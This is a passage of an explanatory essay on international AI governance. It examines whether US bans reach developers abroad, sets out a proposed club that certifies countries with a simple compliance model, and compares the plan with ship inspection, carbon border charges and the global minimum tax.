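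American courts presume that a law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, so the summary's phrase "no person or entity" may not cover everyone everywhere. The ban on funding would probably cover an American parent company that pays for a foreign laboratory, because the payment comes from the United States. The ban is much less certain to cover a foreign subsidiary that pays for its own research, or an American engineer who joins a laboratory in Dubai. Unless the final law contains an explicit provision on conduct abroad, like the one for biological weapons, developers would have a good argument that the ban doesn't apply abroad.

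The sponsors' plan for export controls may matter more than the rule's wording. A developer that moved abroad would still need chips, and judging by Woodruff's argument about leaving the United States, the US government could make them very hard to get.

### Certifying countries instead of firms

Countries that act together can deny a developer more customers and more chips than any of them could alone. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a club with membership rules:

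1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards and set up national regulators to apply them.
2. A new International AI Organization checks whether each country has adopted the standards and can enforce them. It certifies countries, not firms.
3. Members ban imports of products if AI from an uncertified country played a part in making them.
4. Members can also refuse to export advanced chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.

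GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* adds that a country could fail because its rules are too lax or because it doesn't enforce them. A haven therefore couldn't pass by copying the standards into law without enforcing them.

An ordinary rule on sales lets a developer make a safe version for strict markets and train whatever it likes at home. Under this plan, members would refuse even the safe version if the developer's home country let other developers train dangerous models. Developers there would lose business because of their government's lax rules, and so have a reason to lobby for stricter ones.

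National regulators would inspect developers in their own countries, so an American laboratory wouldn't have to reveal its methods to international inspectors, who might pass them to rivals. In one version of the plan, countries would license large data centres, the firms that train large models, and each model that takes more than 10^24 operations to train. That is a hundredth of the threshold in SB 53.

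The club could also make enforcement a condition of certification, so a member that kept buying from uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. Members of an international agreement often leave the burden of punishing offenders to one another. Under this condition, each member would have to join in the punishment or lose access to the others' markets. But Trager and colleagues warn that if a few large markets left, the arrangement could unravel.

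The import ban would be difficult to enforce because customs officers can't easily tell which model helped to write the software in a car. Trager and colleagues accept that controls on software would need further development.

Agreeing on standards will also take work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all of these governments, which include the EU, South Korea and Singapore, regulate the same subjects in similar terms but differ on nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold. Without a common definition, two countries that both claim to regulate powerful models can be referring to different models.

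### How large the club must be

Let P be a firm's yearly profit worldwide, s the share of it that comes from the club's members, and C the yearly cost of compliance. The firm earns P − C if it complies, and (1 − s)P if it refuses and loses its customers in the club. It complies when

P − C > (1 − s)P

which simplifies to

sP > C

If the firm's profit P is 1,000 and its compliance cost C is 150, it would comply only if the club provided more than 15% of that profit. If the club provided 10%, the firm would leave because it would lose only 100, but at 20% it would comply to avoid losing 200.

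On these figures, the EU could impose the rule without any partners on a developer that earned a fifth of its profit there. But the calculation assumes that the club catches every firm that cheats, and that ignoring the rule doesn't help a firm to earn more elsewhere. Here is how the answer changes if we vary the assumptions one at a time:

| Situation | Share of the firm's profit the club needs |
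|---|---|
| The original case | More than 15% |
| The club catches half of the firms that cheat | More than 30% |
| The club catches one in ten | No club is large enough |
| An unrestricted product earns 20% more outside the club | More than about 29% |
| Compliance costs 600 instead of 150 | More than 60% |

If the chance of getting caught is q, and the only penalty is exclusion from the club's markets, a firm that cheats expects to lose qsP. To deter cheating, the club needs qsP to be greater than C. Doubling the detection rate therefore has the same effect as doubling the share of the firm's profit that comes from the club's markets. Fines would also deter cheating if the club could collect them.

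The last row might describe a rule that stops a developer from selling its best model. If the developer earned half its profit in the United States, no club could make it obey that rule unless the United States joined.

### Developers with no market to lose

For a criminal group, or a laboratory that trains a powerful model only for its own use, s is zero and the size of the club makes no difference. The club has more influence if the laboratory's parent company sells other products, or if investors expect the laboratory to sell something later.

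State support can also be worth more to a developer than access to the club's market. Suppose a government will pay the developer 900 a year to continue an unrestricted project. Complying would then cost the developer 1,050 a year, the 900 in support plus the original 150. That is more than its entire profit of 1,000, so it would not comply even if refusing meant losing every customer in the world. Chip controls may still slow it down by denying it equipment, however much money it has. Trager and colleagues leave military projects out of their plan.

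A club might persuade a developer to test a model before letting anyone download its weights, but nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Someone who downloads the model and removes its safeguards has no sales to lose, and needs far less computing power to run it than the developer needed to train it. One release from outside the club would be enough to make a dangerous model available everywhere. To prevent that, the club would need to include every country where someone could train and publish such a model, however few customers those countries have.

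### Ships, carbon and tax

Governments have tried this approach in other industries, with mixed results. Trager and colleagues cite research which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

Nussbaum used ships registered in Panama and Liberia as an example of how owners escape strict rules. Since 1982, though, a group of mostly European countries has inspected foreign ships in its ports under the Paris Memorandum. Inspectors apply the same international safety conventions to every ship, even if the country whose flag it flies never signed them. They can detain a ship until its owner repairs serious faults, and a ship that fails repeatedly can lose access to every port in the group. They also inspect ships more often if they fly flags with poor records, which gives owners a reason to avoid those flags.

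The share of these inspections that ended in detention fell from about 9.5% in 2000 to less than 5% in 2005, though changes in which ships the inspectors chose may explain part of the fall. Liberia has since become one of the flags with a good record, so an open registry doesn't have to remain a haven. But the system can't control a ship that never visits a strict port. Hundreds of old tankers now carry Russian and Iranian oil to buyers that don't enforce Western sanctions. An AI developer with no customers in the club is in much the same position as these tankers.

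The EU's newer carbon border charge has applied since January 2026 to imports such as steel, cement and fertiliser, though importers don't start buying the certificates until February 2027. The charge covers the carbon emitted in making the goods, minus any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. A foreign government that introduces its own carbon price can therefore keep money that would otherwise go to the EU. Turkey, which sells heavily to Europe, passed a law in 2025 to create a carbon market.

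It is too early to measure how much the charge reduces emissions, and most studies of Europe's carbon market had found little leakage for it to prevent. Producers can also send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without making any of it more cleanly. Similarly, if a club checked only the products it imported, AI developers could sell tested models to its members and untested ones elsewhere. The rule on uncertified countries would make that harder.

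The global minimum tax has gone furthest in removing the advantage of a haven. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that multinationals with revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country. If a company pays 5% on a profit of $100 million in a haven, its home country can collect the missing $10 million, and if it doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. The haven gains nothing by charging less, so it may as well collect the money itself. Bermuda, which previously had no corporate income tax, introduced a 15% tax on multinationals of that size in 2025.

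But President Trump rejected the agreement in January 2025, and Congress considered extra taxes on investors from countries that applied it to American firms. The other G7 countries conceded in June. In January 2026 the wider group agreed to exempt American-owned multinationals from the rules that let other countries top up their tax, although each country can still charge them a minimum tax on the profits they earn there.

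Port inspection has the best record of the three, partly because inspectors can see a cracked hull and hold the ship until the owner repairs it. AI regulators don't yet have an equally dependable test for a dangerous model. The minimum tax is a closer political parallel to AI because so many of the companies it covers are American. It worked on small havens, but its supporters then gave way to the United States.

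### Retaliation, sovereignty and poorer countries

A club that excludes American or Chinese models should expect retaliation. In 2012 the EU began to charge foreign airlines for carbon emitted on flights to and from Europe. China told its airlines not to take part, and Congress allowed the US government to forbid American airlines to comply. The EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents. If a home government forbids its developers to comply, the club can't persuade them to comply by offering a larger market.

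Members can reduce this risk by applying the same rules to their own developers and accepting another country's tests when they are as good as their own. The risk would fall much further if the United States joined. That is easier to imagine now that the US government has its own framework for testing frontier models, but the framework is voluntary and falls far short of a ban on imports.

The club might also break trade law. World Trade Organization rules allow some restrictions that protect life and health, but certifying whole countries can cause problems, as a dispute over shrimp showed. The United States banned shrimp from countries that didn't require fishing boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the organisation's appeal judges accepted the aim but objected to how the ban worked, partly because it excluded shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boats that caught it did protect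 turtles. They approved a more flexible version in 2001. An AI club could likewise let a developer in an uncertified country prove that it meets the standard. That would be fairer to the developer but put less pressure on its government.

Some governments will object that foreigners are writing their laws. Trager and colleagues answer that each country would keep its own regulator and choose how to meet the standards. It is also normal for countries to set conditions on imports. That defence is less convincing for export controls, which deny other countries equipment they may need for harmless purposes. *Export Restrictions in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* treats such controls as a possible form of economic coercion and notes that they can also harm third parties.

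Poorer countries have reason to worry because many lack the staff to regulate AI, and they may have little say over the standards. The plan is modeled partly on the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being listed reduces capital flows into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. An AI club could do similar harm to a country whose only failing is a shortage of trained inspectors.

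Trager and colleagues suggest that the new organisation could monitor firms for countries that ask it to, share safe AI technology, and reserve places on its board for countries without frontier developers. In aviation, the UN's agency and several governments gave similar help to Kyrgyzstan after a 2016 audit, sending experts and donating training to help resolve a safety concern. A country with no frontier developers or very large data centres poses little danger while it builds a regulator, so the club could give it a temporary certificate and withdraw the certificate if a developer tried to use the country as a haven.
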